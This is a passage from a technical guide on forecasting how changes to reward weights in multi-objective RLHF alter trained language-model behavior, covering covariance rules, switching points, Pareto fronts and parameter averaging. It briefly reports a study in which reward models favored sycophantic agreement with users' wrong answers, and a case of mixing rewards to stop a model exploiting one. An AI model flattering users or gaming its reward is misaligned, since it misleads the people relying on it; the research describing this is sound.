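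w·V(w) − K(w) ≥ w·V(w′) − K(w′)

w′·V(w′) − K(w′) ≥ w′·V(w) − K(w)

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties and leaves

(w′ − w)·(V(w′) − V(w)) ≥ 0

If only one weight changes, raising it can never lower that component's average score. If several change, the constraint applies to the combination. For example, a developer might change the weights in M3OPD-Reasoner from 0.9 accuracy plus 0.1 format to 0.8 plus 0.2. Then −0.1 times the change in accuracy plus 0.1 times the change in format must be at least zero. So format must gain at least as much as accuracy does, though both could rise or both could fall. The inequality doesn't constrain behaviors outside the reward.

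The proof doesn't use the formula for π\*, so it also applies to networks too limited to represent π\*, as long as each run finds the best policy its network can reach. Suppose a developer raises the brevity weight from 0.5 to 1.0 and average brevity falls from 0.62 to 0.55, a larger drop than the variation between repeated runs. The stated objective can't explain this drop, so either the optimizer didn't reach the best policy or normalization changed the objective being optimized. This conclusion holds only if β and the reference policy stay the same and brevity is measured on the training prompts. On other prompts, a drop might only mean that the model generalizes poorly.

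Decoupled normalization can violate the inequality as early as the first update. For example, suppose two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of 0.8, and the first weight rises by 1 while the second falls by 0.4. With the raw sum, this change lowers the two averages by 0.6 and 6 times the step size. With decoupled normalization, leaving out GDPO's batch step, it raises them by 0.68 and 2.0 times the step size. The left side of the inequality is then 0.68 − 0.4 × 2.0 = −0.12. A violation can therefore occur without a bug, but it does mean that the configured weights no longer describe what training maximizes.

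The inequality also has a geometric explanation. The average of β log Z(x) over prompts is a convex function of the weights, and its slope with respect to each weight is that component's average score. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the one-reward case, where the first derivative of log Z is the mean reward and the second is the reward's variance, which can't be negative.

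Developers can use this function in reverse to find the weight that produces a desired average score. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) calculates the weights for safety constraints this way before training starts. In the four-response example, a developer who wants 80% of the answers to be brief would add 0.69 to the brevity weight.

### Why longer training acts like a smaller β

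All of this assumes that training reaches the optimum, and real runs often stop earlier. In the simplest case there is no KL penalty, and each update multiplies every response's probability by exp(ηR) and renormalizes, where η is the step size. After T updates, the policy is proportional to

π_ref · exp(ηT·R)

This is exactly the optimal policy for β = 1/(ηT), so training twice as long has the same effect as halving β. With η = 0.01, for example, 100 updates correspond to β = 1 and 200 updates to β = 0.5.

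With a KL penalty and very small updates, the run behaves as though it had reached the optimum for a coefficient of β / (1 − exp(−ηβT)). Early on this is close to 1/(ηT), whatever value of β the developer chose, and it falls toward β as training continues. In a short run, then, the covariance still gives the direction of a change, but the learning rate and the number of steps determine its size. A general form of the rule is

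change in average f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr)

where Δr is the change in each response's reward, equal to Δwᵢrᵢ when one weight changes. The coefficient κ is 1/β at the optimum and about ηT early in training.

### Forecasts fixed before 54 training runs

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They started with a reward model, a network trained to score responses, and made eight altered copies that valued headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did. They also made one unaltered control copy. They trained each of six starting policies with each of the nine copies for 200 steps. They used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard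 deviation.

Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, scored them with every copy, and recorded the covariances. Following a rule set in advance, they left two altered copies out of the main analysis because 48% of the answers with one copy and 30% with the other had grown to the length limit. The other six copies and four features gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign at all six starting policies, and all 20 went in the forecast direction.

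A cruder method also got all 20 directions right, so the directions alone don't show that the covariance rule is better. For the cruder method, the researchers measured how far the score fell when they deleted a feature from a response, then used the covariances between features to predict the changes. The covariance rule predicted the sizes of the changes better, explaining 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the cruder method. Nearly all of the gap came from length, where the covariance rule explained 84% and the cruder method explained 7%. Copies that rewarded headers more also gave higher scores to the long responses in which headers appear, and a list of the edited features didn't include that effect. Developers should therefore base predictions on a component's actual scores rather than a description of what the component is supposed to reward.

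Wang and colleagues fitted κ for each feature after seeing the results, so the 82% isn't a pure forecast either. The fitted values were 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length. The configured β was 0.005, so a forecaster who used 1/β = 200 would have predicted changes four to five times too large.

A better test is to fix κ and apply it to new changes, as the researchers did when they replaced the reward model with one of three others. They predicted all seven stable directions correctly and explained 66% of the size of the changes. The share was 74% after they added three more starting policies. However, one value of κ doesn't suit every behavior. For resource lists, which only 3% of responses contained, the fitted κ was 3.9.

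Shapira and colleagues provide a weaker test that covers only the direction of the change in behavior. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and compared their average reward scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew several responses from a model, without training it, and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

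Neither experiment changed one weight in a sum of rewards. The closest case is a check by Wang and colleagues on earlier runs with four strengths of a length penalty. They ranked the runs by the gap between the training reward and the score from two stronger reward models. The covariances gave the correct order at steps 100 and 150, but the researchers already knew the outcomes and had only four settings to rank.

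### Does training ever reach the optimum?

A low κ could mean the runs were too short or that they were heading for a different endpoint. To distinguish between these explanations, Wang and colleagues raised the value of headers and list markers and trained for 400 steps at three values of β. The table shows the change in the number of formatting elements per response.

| β | Initial change per step | Level at which it settles | Time constant, in steps |
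|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.150 | 7.4 | 42 |
| 0.005 | 0.122 | 6.0 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 3.9 | 17 |

The theory correctly predicts that the initial speed doesn't depend on β. It also predicts that doubling β halves both the final level and the time constant, but both fell by less than that. Stopping early doesn't fully explain the difference, because the curves do level off. Replacing β with β + 0.0065 makes the theory fit the curves well, as though something else were also holding the policy back. The researchers conjecture that finite step sizes or clipping might have this effect.

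The extra term varies, so another developer couldn't reuse its value. In a later test, it was 0.0029 for an increase in the value of formatting and zero for a decrease. At β = 0.005, the response to the increase was also only 0.52 times the forecast that included the 0.0065 term. That ratio corresponds to a κ of about 45, which agrees with the values fitted in the main experiment.

A developer who has an earlier pair of runs that differ in one weight can estimate κ by dividing the observed difference in a behavior by that behavior's covariance with Δr at the start of training. The developer can then use this κ for other changes with the same algorithm, learning rate and number of steps.

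### Normalized advantages, clipping and limited capacity

Group normalization changes the formula because raising one weight also changes the divisor σ_R. Early in training, the effect of wᵢ on a behavior f within a prompt is then proportional to

ρ(f, rᵢ) − ρ(f, R) · ρ(rᵢ, R)

where ρ stands for correlation and ρ(rᵢ, R) is the component's influence. The result can have the opposite sign to the plain covariance. If the three correlations are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, f goes along with the component, but the expression equals 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Raising the weight makes f grow more slowly, since normalization shrinks the other components that were favoring f even more strongly.

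In practice the correction may be small. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with GRPO from three starting policies and predicted all 22 stable directions. Over steps 20–30, the normalized covariance explained 90% of the size of the changes, and the plain covariance explained 86%. By step 200 the two did equally well.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Raising a reward weight then tends to raise β, so a forecast made at the old β will usually overestimate the effect. The inequality still holds if both runs end at the same divergence, because the penalties cancel as before.

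Clipping limits each update, so a run can fall behind the idealized path when the advantages are large. Limited capacity causes a different error. The formula treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that shortens answers to coding questions may also shorten answers to medical ones. Averaging covariances over prompts doesn't account for this effect.

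Training can also stall far from the optimum. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient vanishes when the rewards for responses to the same prompt hardly vary, so the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. If one response in 10,000 scores very high, the closed-form optimum may give it most of the probability, but a run that samples eight responses per prompt will rarely generate it.

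### Covariances change as the policy moves

In the four-response example, the slope starts at −0.25 and shrinks to −0.11 after the brevity weight rises by 1.0, because few caveats remain. Real policies can change less regularly. After 400 steps, Wang and colleagues sampled new responses and remeasured the covariance between formatting and the change in reward. At β = 0.02, the covariance was 0.68 times its original value for the policy trained to use more formatting and 2.08 times for the policy trained to use less. At β = 0.005, the covariance for the policy trained to use less formatting had changed sign, and the researchers don't know why.

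This matches an error in the main experiment. In the two copies that were rewarded less for headers, the number of headers fell two to three times as much as forecast, although the forecast had been close over steps 20–30.

Forecasts of quality failed sooner than forecasts of formatting. The quality forecast used the covariances to rank the six altered copies by the gap between training reward and stronger judges. It almost perfectly matched the observed ranking over steps 20–30, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by steps 160–200 the correlation was −0.77. The observed ranking had reversed between those periods, so a developer relying on a 30-step trial run would have been just as wrong. The three replacement reward models stayed in their forecast order to the end.

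The reversal was associated with how far each policy had moved from its starting point, and the policies moved furthest when the new reward model rewarded headers less. If a change lowers the weight on something the model already does often, it makes sense to track the KL divergence from the start of the run, and to sample new responses and recompute the covariances at a checkpoint.

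## Find where a change does nothing and where it causes a jump

The covariance rule describes small changes to an objective with a KL penalty. If the penalty is absent or very small, changing a weight may leave the best policy unchanged or replace it with a very different one. This depends on whether the change crosses a switching point, a weight at which one policy starts to score higher than another. A developer can estimate these points from the scores of existing policies.

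### One straight line per policy

Take two reward components with weights w and 1 − w, and no KL penalty. A policy that averages V₁ on the first component and V₂ on the second has a weighted score of

wV₁ + (1 − w)V₂

Each policy's score, plotted against w, is a straight line. The best achievable score at any w is the height of the highest line there. With a finite number of policies, the graph of the best score therefore consists of straight pieces joined at corners. Roijers and colleagues describe this function in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) as piecewise linear and convex, meaning it bends only upward. One policy stays the best along each straight piece, and another takes over at each corner.

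Suppose only three policies are possible, with average scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (m, m). Their weighted scores are w, 1 − w and m. The compromise policy (m, m) scores highest when m is larger than both w and 1 − w.

With m = 0.6, the compromise wins for every w between 0.4 and 0.6, so moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 changes nothing. Moving it less than half as far, from 0.38 to 0.42, replaces (0, 1) with (0.6, 0.6).

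With m = 0.4, the compromise is never the best policy, because the better of the other two always scores at least 0.5. The best policy jumps from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at w = 0.5, and both component averages change by 1.

Halving the weight on length may have had so little effect in the GDPO experiments because the weight was in a flat range, though a reward component that is easy to satisfy could produce the same result.

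Zero is often a switching point too, so adding a component with even a tiny weight can change behavior a lot. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that when a policy is trained with zero weight on one component, it may be possible to improve that component without making the others worse. Suppose two policies both average 0.8 on correctness, but one averages 0.3 on brevity and the other 0.6. Their total rewards are equal when brevity has zero weight, but the second policy's is higher at any positive weight, however small.

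### Compromises that no fixed weights select

When m = 0.4, no choice of w selects the compromise, even though it still beats each of the other policies on one component. If these three are the only options, all of them lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one component without losing on another.

A graph with one reward component on each axis and one point per policy shows why. For fixed weights, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. The best policy is the last available point the line touches as it moves toward higher scores. Changing the weights tilts the line, but a point in a dent of the front is never the last one it touches, whatever the tilt.

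Engineers knew of this limit long before anyone trained language models this way. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, call it well known that weighted sums reach all parts of the front only when the front is convex, and give a geometrical argument for it. (They minimize the objectives. For rewards, which training maximizes, the front has to bulge toward higher scores.)

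Roijers and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three sites. Two sites each have a different mineral, and the third has some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but there may be no weights that give it the highest weighted sum.

A developer in this position can change the formula instead of searching for better weights. For example, if each response's reward is the lower of its two scores, responses scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1) get 0 and one scoring (0.4, 0.4) gets 0.4, so the compromise gets the highest reward. Roijers and colleagues discuss a more general rule, the Tchebycheff function, which mainly penalizes the largest weighted shortfall from a target. For any policy on the front, some choice of weights makes this function select it.

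### When randomizing fills the gaps

One reply is that a policy can mix kinds of response. If it responds in the first way half the time and in the second way the other half, it averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise's (0.4, 0.4) on both components. The compromise is then no longer on the Pareto front, so the weighted sum loses nothing by not selecting it.

Roijers and colleagues give a general version of this argument, which they credit to Vamplew and colleagues. If a set of policies contains a best one for every choice of weights, then choosing among them at random with suitable probabilities can match or beat any other policy on average. In their example, three actions score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and an even mixture of the first two averages (1.5, 1.5).

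The argument is correct if the developer allows random choices and cares only about averages over many responses. Language models normally sample their responses, so the first condition usually holds, but developers often care about individual responses too. A medical assistant that gives a safe but useless answer half the time and a useful but dangerous one the rest of the time may have good averages on both components, but most developers would prefer a moderately safe and useful answer every time. Roijers and colleagues make a similar point about treatment decisions, where choosing at random may be inappropriate.

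Even when a mixture is acceptable, a weighted sum doesn't select a particular one. At w = 0.5, every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same weighted score, and at any other w one of the pure policies scores highest. The developer has to set the proportions in some other way. If the model is later run so that it always chooses the most probable response, a 51–49 mixture will produce the same response every time.

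### A KL penalty turns the jump into a steep slope

With a KL penalty, the closed-form policy from the previous section determines the proportions. Suppose that a prompt has two responses, scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the reference policy produces them equally often. The first response's composite reward exceeds the second's by 2w − 1, so the optimal policy gives it the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2w − 1)/β))

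At β = 0.05, moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 raises this probability from 12% to 88%. The same move at β = 0.5 raises it only from 45% to 55%. In general, the probability climbs from 12% to 88% over an interval of w that is 2β wide. A developer who has estimated κ from earlier runs should use 2/κ as the width instead.

The reference policy also shifts the switching point. If it produces the first response 1,000 times less often than the second, the two become equally likely only at w = 0.67, again with β = 0.05.

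A compromise that no weight makes the highest-scoring response is still hard to reach with a penalty. If we add a third response that scores (0.4, 0.4), and the reference policy produces all three equally often, the probability of this compromise at β = 0.05 peaks at only 6%, when w = 0.5. A larger β raises the peak toward one third, the compromise's probability under the reference policy, but no choice of β and w raises it further.

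Group normalization can make the jump sharper. In a group split evenly between the first two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1 at w = 0.51, the same as at w = 0.9. At w = 0.49, the signs reverse. The training signal is therefore just as strong near the switching point as far from it. Other differences between the responses soften this effect because they keep the standard deviation from getting close to zero.

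Averages over many prompts can hide the jumps. Suppose 1,000 prompts have switching points spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving w from 0.45 to 0.55 crosses 250 of those points, so the average scores change gradually even though the response to each of those 250 prompts may change completely.

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize texts, using several weightings of two reward models. For news, one reward model judged completeness and the other factuality. The runs formed a front of intermediate trade-offs rather than clustering at the two extremes. The summary of each text may have changed gradually as the weights changed, or abruptly at weights that differed between texts. Average scores can't distinguish these two possibilities.

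### Re-score stored policies to find the switching points

A developer can look for switching points using policies from earlier runs, including intermediate checkpoints. The developer samples responses from each policy on the same prompts and records the average of each reward component before weighting. These averages determine each policy's line, so the developer can compute its score under any new weights without more sampling or training.

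Suppose that a developer has trained policy A at w = 0.9 and policy B at w = 0.5, and has kept an older checkpoint, C. The weight w applies to correctness and 1 − w to brevity. (The numbers are invented, and there is no KL penalty yet.)

| Policy | Correctness | Brevity | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.69 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.550 | 0.645 | 0.750 |
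| B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.628 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.680 |

If A leads B by g₁ on the first component and B leads A by g₂ on the second, their lines cross at

w = g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)

Here that is 0.40/0.58, or 0.69. C is never the best of the three, although it beats A on brevity and B on correctness.

The crossing, at w = 0.69, is a good place for a test run because an undiscovered policy could improve on A and B by more there than at any other weight between 0.5 and 0.9. The best achievable score is convex in w, so it can't rise above the straight line that joins the best scores at w = 0.5 and w = 0.9. At the crossing, that line is at 0.703 and A and B both score 0.645, so the gain could be at most 0.058.

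Suppose that the test run at 0.69 produces a policy D that averages 0.77 on correctness and 0.45 on brevity, for a score of 0.671. The switching points are now 0.625, between B and D, and 0.833, between D and A. The developer can forecast that lowering w from 0.80 to 0.70 will change nothing, while lowering it from 0.65 to 0.60 will lower correctness by 15 points and raise brevity by 25. Further test runs at the two new switching points would check this forecast.

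If the run at 0.69 had instead scored no higher than A and B, convexity would have ruled out a better policy anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. This assumes that every run finds the best policy for its weights. If a run stalls early, we could wrongly conclude that an interval contains no better policy.

With a KL penalty, the developer also records each policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and subtracts β times that divergence from its score. The crossing moves to

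w = (g₂ + k) / (g₁ + g₂)

where k is β times A's divergence minus β times B's. If the divergences are 8 and 12 and β is 0.005, then k = −0.02 and the crossing moves from 0.69 to 0.66. A policy trained at the crossing may then be a blend of A and B, because the penalty rounds off the corner.

Measurement error also shifts the predicted crossing. In the example without a penalty, an error of 0.02 in B's correctness could put it anywhere from 0.67 to 0.71. To test a predicted jump, a developer should do one run below that range and one above it. Decoupled normalization adds further error by changing the effective weights.

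Rame and colleagues cite earlier work warning that small changes in preferences can change the solution a lot, and conclude that training must cover a fine grid of weights. Searching for the weights at which the best policy changes can require fewer runs, because one policy remains best across the whole range between changes. This saves fewer runs when the Pareto front is smooth and every weighting has a slightly different best policy.

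On a smooth front, a developer can work backward from a desired trade-off to the weights. *Pareto Analysis in Multiobjective Optimization Using the Colinearity Theorem and Scaling Method* (Kasprzak and Lewis, 2001) does this for engineering designs by fitting a polynomial to the front and using its geometry to find the weights that make a chosen point optimal. For two components, the slope of the front gives the ratio of the weights. If brevity falls by two points for every point of correctness gained, correctness needs twice the weight of brevity, so w = 0.67. A small change in the weights moves the best policy a long way where the front is nearly straight, but even a large change may not move it at a sharp corner.

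A model that takes the weights as part of its prompt could supply candidate policies with less compute. Lee and colleagues trained one with instructions such as to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what it takes to train a separate policy for each weighting. The quality of such a model depends on the weightings used in training. When they concentrated training on balanced weightings, the model covered the front well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humor and helpfulness. They note that developers can't know before training which weightings will be hard, so a range of weights where the model's behavior stays flat needs checking with a dedicated training run.

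### Forecast the gain from each weighting

Re-scoring compares only policies that already exist. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) forecasts how much an existing policy would improve with a fixed number of further training steps under each possible weighting.

They first train several policies with evenly spaced weights, because early learning is too noisy to predict. Then, for each policy and each component, they fit the curve

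gain = A · (e^(a(ω − b)) − 1) / (e^(a(ω − b)) + 1) + c

where ω is the component's weight. This is an S-shaped curve centered on the weight b, where the gain is c. The gain levels off at c − A for low weights and c + A for high ones, and a sets how steep the rise between them is. The fit uses the recorded gains of policies with similar scores. It assumes that a component improves at least as much when it has more weight, and that the improvement is bounded on both sides.

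Such a curve can represent flat ranges as well as a jump. With A = 0.2, a = 20, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the forecast gain by 0.30, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it by less than 0.01. But the curve has only one step, so it would smooth the two steps in the three-policy example with m = 0.6 into one.

Xu and colleagues add the forecast gains to each policy's current scores and choose the pairs of policy and weighting that should improve the Pareto front most. They train each chosen policy with its paired weighting, add the results to the records, and fit the curves again.

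They tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with six runs per task. Most tasks traded forward speed against energy efficiency or jumping height. One measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that the discovered policies match or beat. Compared with picking policies and weightings at random, choosing them by forecast increased hypervolume on all seven tasks, with gains of 1% on HalfCheetah, 17% on Walker2d and 45% on Humanoid. It also left smaller gaps between neighboring policies on the front on every task.

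This is only indirect evidence that the forecasts were accurate, because they just had to be good enough to pick useful runs. Another baseline, MOEA/D, makes no forecasts but shares good policies between weightings. It achieved slightly higher hypervolume than the new method on two tasks, Hopper-v2 and Humanoid, but its policies were spread much less evenly along the front.

The robots' behavior also jumped in ways that were not visible in the scores. On Walker2d, the policies fell into four families, each covering a continuous stretch of the front. The families moved with different gaits, so a small change of preference at the boundary between two families required an abrupt switch from one to the other. A forecaster who tracked only speed and energy efficiency could have predicted both scores well and still missed the change of gait. However, these policies started from random parameters,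 and language-model policies that start from the same pretrained network may stay more alike.

The method failed at the end of the Walker2d front where speed was high and energy efficiency low. Policies heading there stalled for a long time before improving. Because the curves are fitted to past gains, they forecast little improvement for these policies, and the algorithm trained other policies instead. MOEA/D did find that part of the front. So when a forecast shows no change from a new weighting, the earlier runs may just have been too short. A developer can check this by training one run at that weighting for longer.

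## Preview the new policy by averaging model parameters

Re-scoring requires stored policies, and each one normally takes a training run to produce. Parameter averaging produces many candidate policies from a few runs. A developer trains one model per reward component, then takes weighted averages of the models' parameters. Each average is a working model, so the developer can read its responses and measure any behavior in them before choosing new reward weights. The averages are often good policies, but they can differ a lot from the policies that training on the weighted rewards would produce.

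### From two experts to a range of mixtures

Rame and colleagues call this method rewarded soups. With two components, it has four steps:

1. Copy one pretrained model twice. Train one copy on the first component alone and the other on the second alone, with the same settings. This gives two experts with parameters θ₁ and θ₂.
2. Choose a coefficient λ between 0 and 1 and compute (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. Every parameter of the new model is a weighted average of the two experts' values.
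3. Sample responses from this mixture on held-out prompts and record the average score on each component.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and keep the mixture with the preferred trade-off.

Only the first step involves training. With more components, each one has its own expert and coefficient, and the coefficients add up to 1.

Averaging parameters relies on the experts staying close to their shared starting point. A network's output isn't linear in its parameters, but between two nearby sets of parameters it changes almost in a straight line, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs. Halving the distance between the experts cuts the error in this approximation to about a quarter.

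Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first, linear mode connectivity, is that a mixture scores at least as high on every component as the weighted average of the experts' scores. For example, if two experts score (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7), their equal mixture should score at least (0.6, 0.5). The second is that the mixtures cover the Pareto front, so that each combination of scores on the front can be reached with some λ.

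They prove approximate versions only for quadratic rewards, where a component's score falls with the square of the distance from its expert's parameters. The curvature, which sets how steeply the score falls, may differ between directions. If one component is three times as curved as the other in every direction, then for any reward weights some mixture is exactly optimal. If the ratio varies between directions, no single λ is optimal for every parameter. Suppose that replacing either expert with the other lowers the score on the replaced expert's component by one point. With weights of 0.5 each, the best mixture falls short of the optimum by at most 0.03 points if neither component is more than twice as curved as the other in any direction, and by at most 0.17 points if the ratio can reach ten.

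### Two experts against many weighted runs

Rame and colleagues tested both hypotheses on LLaMA-7B. They trained it with PPO and updated only low-rank adapters, a small set of added parameters. For summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts, they trained one expert on the completeness reward and the other on the factuality reward. They also trained experts to answer technical questions, write movie reviews or act as an assistant.

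The mixtures scored above the straight line between the two experts, as the first hypothesis requires. Their front also passed through the scores of a model trained on the average of the two rewards. For the two summary tasks, Rame and colleagues also used hypervolume to compare the mixtures' whole front with that of their runs at several weightings. Hypervolume here is the area between a front and an ideal point, so smaller is better, unlike in the robot experiments. On news, the mixtures' hypervolume was about 8% worse than that of the weighted runs (0.367 versus 0.340). On Reddit posts, it was less than 1% better (1.176 versus 1.186).

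That is a good result for two training runs per task, but the tests were fairly easy. Responses were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and outside summarization, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate, so the rewards used to train the experts conflicted less. The hypervolumes also lack an estimate of the variation between runs.

It helps to read several mixtures because a behavior can appear in the middle of the range and be absent at both ends. For example, for a story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the completeness expert's summary mentioned mobs killing suspected vampires and no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. The factuality expert's summary mentioned only that vigilante violence had caused widespread panic and death. The summaries from the mixtures at λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 included the claim that mobs had killed nine people, a figure that appears in neither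 expert's summary.

A mixture can also perform better than the weighted run it is meant to forecast. This happened when Rame and colleagues trained an image generator on two similar measures of beauty. They suspect that averaging also reduces the random variation of individual runs. The improvement is useful to a developer who wants a good model, but it would have made forecasts of the weighted runs too optimistic.

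### The right front but the wrong point

A method can match a Pareto front without predicting which policy a given set of reward weights produces. Two methods can trace the same front but reach each point on it at different settings, and they would still have the same hypervolume.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two reward components, −θ² and −9(θ − 1)². An expert trained only on the first component ends at θ = 0, and one trained only on the second ends at θ = 1. Averaging the two experts equally gives θ = 0.5, but training on the equally weighted sum of the components gives θ = 0.9, where their gradients cancel.

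| Policy | θ | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the experts | 0.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | −2.50 |
| Trained on the equally weighted sum | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.09 | −0.90 |

Both policies are on the Pareto front, which consists of all values of θ from 0 to 1. The mixtures cover this front perfectly, so the method passes any test that compares fronts. But a developer who used the equal average to preview equal weights would have mispredicted both components, the second by a factor of 25.

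The factor of 9 causes the error. It makes the second component count for more in the sum but doesn't change the second expert's final parameters, because multiplying a reward by 9 doesn't move its maximum. Training the experts separately therefore hides how much the larger-scale component would dominate a summed reward. For quadratic rewards with the same curvature in every direction, Rame and colleagues derive that the correct coefficients are proportional to each component's reward weight times its curvature. Here the ratio is 1 to 9, so λ = 0.9.

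An image-captioning experiment used two reward components, BLEU1 and ROUGE, which both measure word overlap with reference captions. Setting λ equal to the reward weight was close to optimal. However, a policy that is close to optimal can still behave differently from the optimal one, because the weighted reward is nearly flat around its peak. In the example, moving θ from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the sum only from −0.90 to −1.00, but it lowers the second component from −0.09 to −0.36.

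### Choose λ for a given set of reward weights

How well λ = w works also depends on how long the experts train. Suppose θ starts at 0.5, the weights are 0.5 each, and each run takes one gradient step of size 0.01. The first expert moves to 0.49 and the second to 0.59. Their average is 0.54, the same value that one step on the weighted sum gives. The second expert has moved nine times as far as the first, so the average still reflects the difference in scale. As the runs continue in small steps, the average rises to about 0.67 and then falls back to 0.5 as each expert settles at its own optimum, while the weighted run rises steadily to 0.9.

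Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, turn this connection into a training method. They average the experts every m steps and restart all of them from the average. With m = 1, the method is ordinary training on the weighted reward, and with m equal to the length of the run, it is rewarded soups. They prove a bound on how far the final model can fall short of the optimum, part of which grows with (m − 1)². The proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Frequent averaging should bring the result closer to a weighted run, but the developer then has to choose the weights before training and can't try many values of λ afterward.

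The agreement after one step holds for plain gradient descent on unnormalized rewards. When a component is the only reward, group normalization removes its scale, so after one step on the same responses, averaging with λ = w matches a weighted run with decoupled normalization (GDPO without its batch step). To match the direction of a run that normalizes the sum, the coefficients should be proportional to each weight times its component's standard deviation within prompts. For two equally weighted components with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.75. This rule is less exact with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale every parameter's update, and less reliable as the experts' parameters move apart.

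A developer can calibrate λ with one weighted run. In the example, a run with equal weights has the same scores as the mixture at λ = 0.9, so a unit of weight on the second component counts nine times as much as a unit on the first. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the forecast is λ = 9 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.69, which is the correct optimum here. With a real model, this ratio may change with the weights, so the developer needs a second weighted run to check it.

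Some changes cannot be represented by λ. Because the coefficients add up to 1, doubling every reward weight leaves the mixture unchanged, even though it can have a large effect in a run with a KL penalty.

### Where averaging breaks down

Averaging models trained from different random starting points usually fails, because similar networks can store the same ability in different parameters. Starting all the experts from the same pretrained model avoids this problem, as long as their parameters don't drift too far apart. The averaged models still performed well when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of passes through the data for news summaries and image captions, even though longer training could have separated the experts.

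Conflicting components are a bigger problem. In captioning, training on METEOR, a metric that accounts for synonyms, lowered the scores on the other metrics, and models trained on a weighted sum of BLEU1 and METEOR beat the averaged models. Averaging also did worse in image generation after the researchers added a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. They expect poor results for fully opposed rewards because the experts' parameters end up far apart. Adding a third model to the average, trained on equal weights of BLEU1 and ROUGE, improved the captioning front, so the two experts alone had missed part of it. A developer with compute to spare should therefore also train a model on a mix of the two rewards.

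The number of experts seems to matter less. In captioning, an equal average of five experts improved on the starting model on four of the five metrics, and the exception was the metric the starting model had already been trained on. However, averaging many experts produces a smaller move from the starting model, so it may understate how much a weighted run would change the model. If five experts each move the same distance in perpendicular directions, their equal average moves only 45% as far.

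Some reward components don't produce useful expert models on their own. A model trained only for brevity would learn to say nothing, and its parameters would be of little use in an average. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) had a milder form of this problem in *Conditional Language Policy*, where they mixed 10% ROUGE into experiments meant to use a single reward for factual consistency, to stop the model from exploiting that reward.

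An average may also miss a good compromise that neither expert has learned. In a toy problem by Wang and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two rewards. At equal weights the third response is best, but without a KL penalty neither expert ever gives it. They prove that mixing the experts' logits, the scores from which a model computes its token probabilities, can't recover this response. The proof doesn't cover parameter averaging, but their experiment on the same problem shows that it fails too. A KL penalty makes the failure less likely, because both experts then keep some probability on the third response.

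### Train one model for every weighting

Wang and colleagues propose Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which trains the mixtures themselves. It keeps one copy of some or all of the model's parameters for each reward component. At every training step, it draws random reward weights, averages the copies with those weights, and generates responses from the averaged model. It then scores the responses using the same reward weights and updates the copies, changing those with larger weights more.

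CLP fixes the main weakness of rewarded soups as a forecast because it scores each mixture on the weighted sum of rewards, so a component with a large scale affects the result much as it would in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues rescaled their rewards to lie roughly between 0 and 1 so that none would dominate. CLP can also preview a change in the KL penalty by including the reference policy's parameters in the average. When the penalty is about twice the smallest one used in training, CLP's formula gives the reference policy half the weight in that average.

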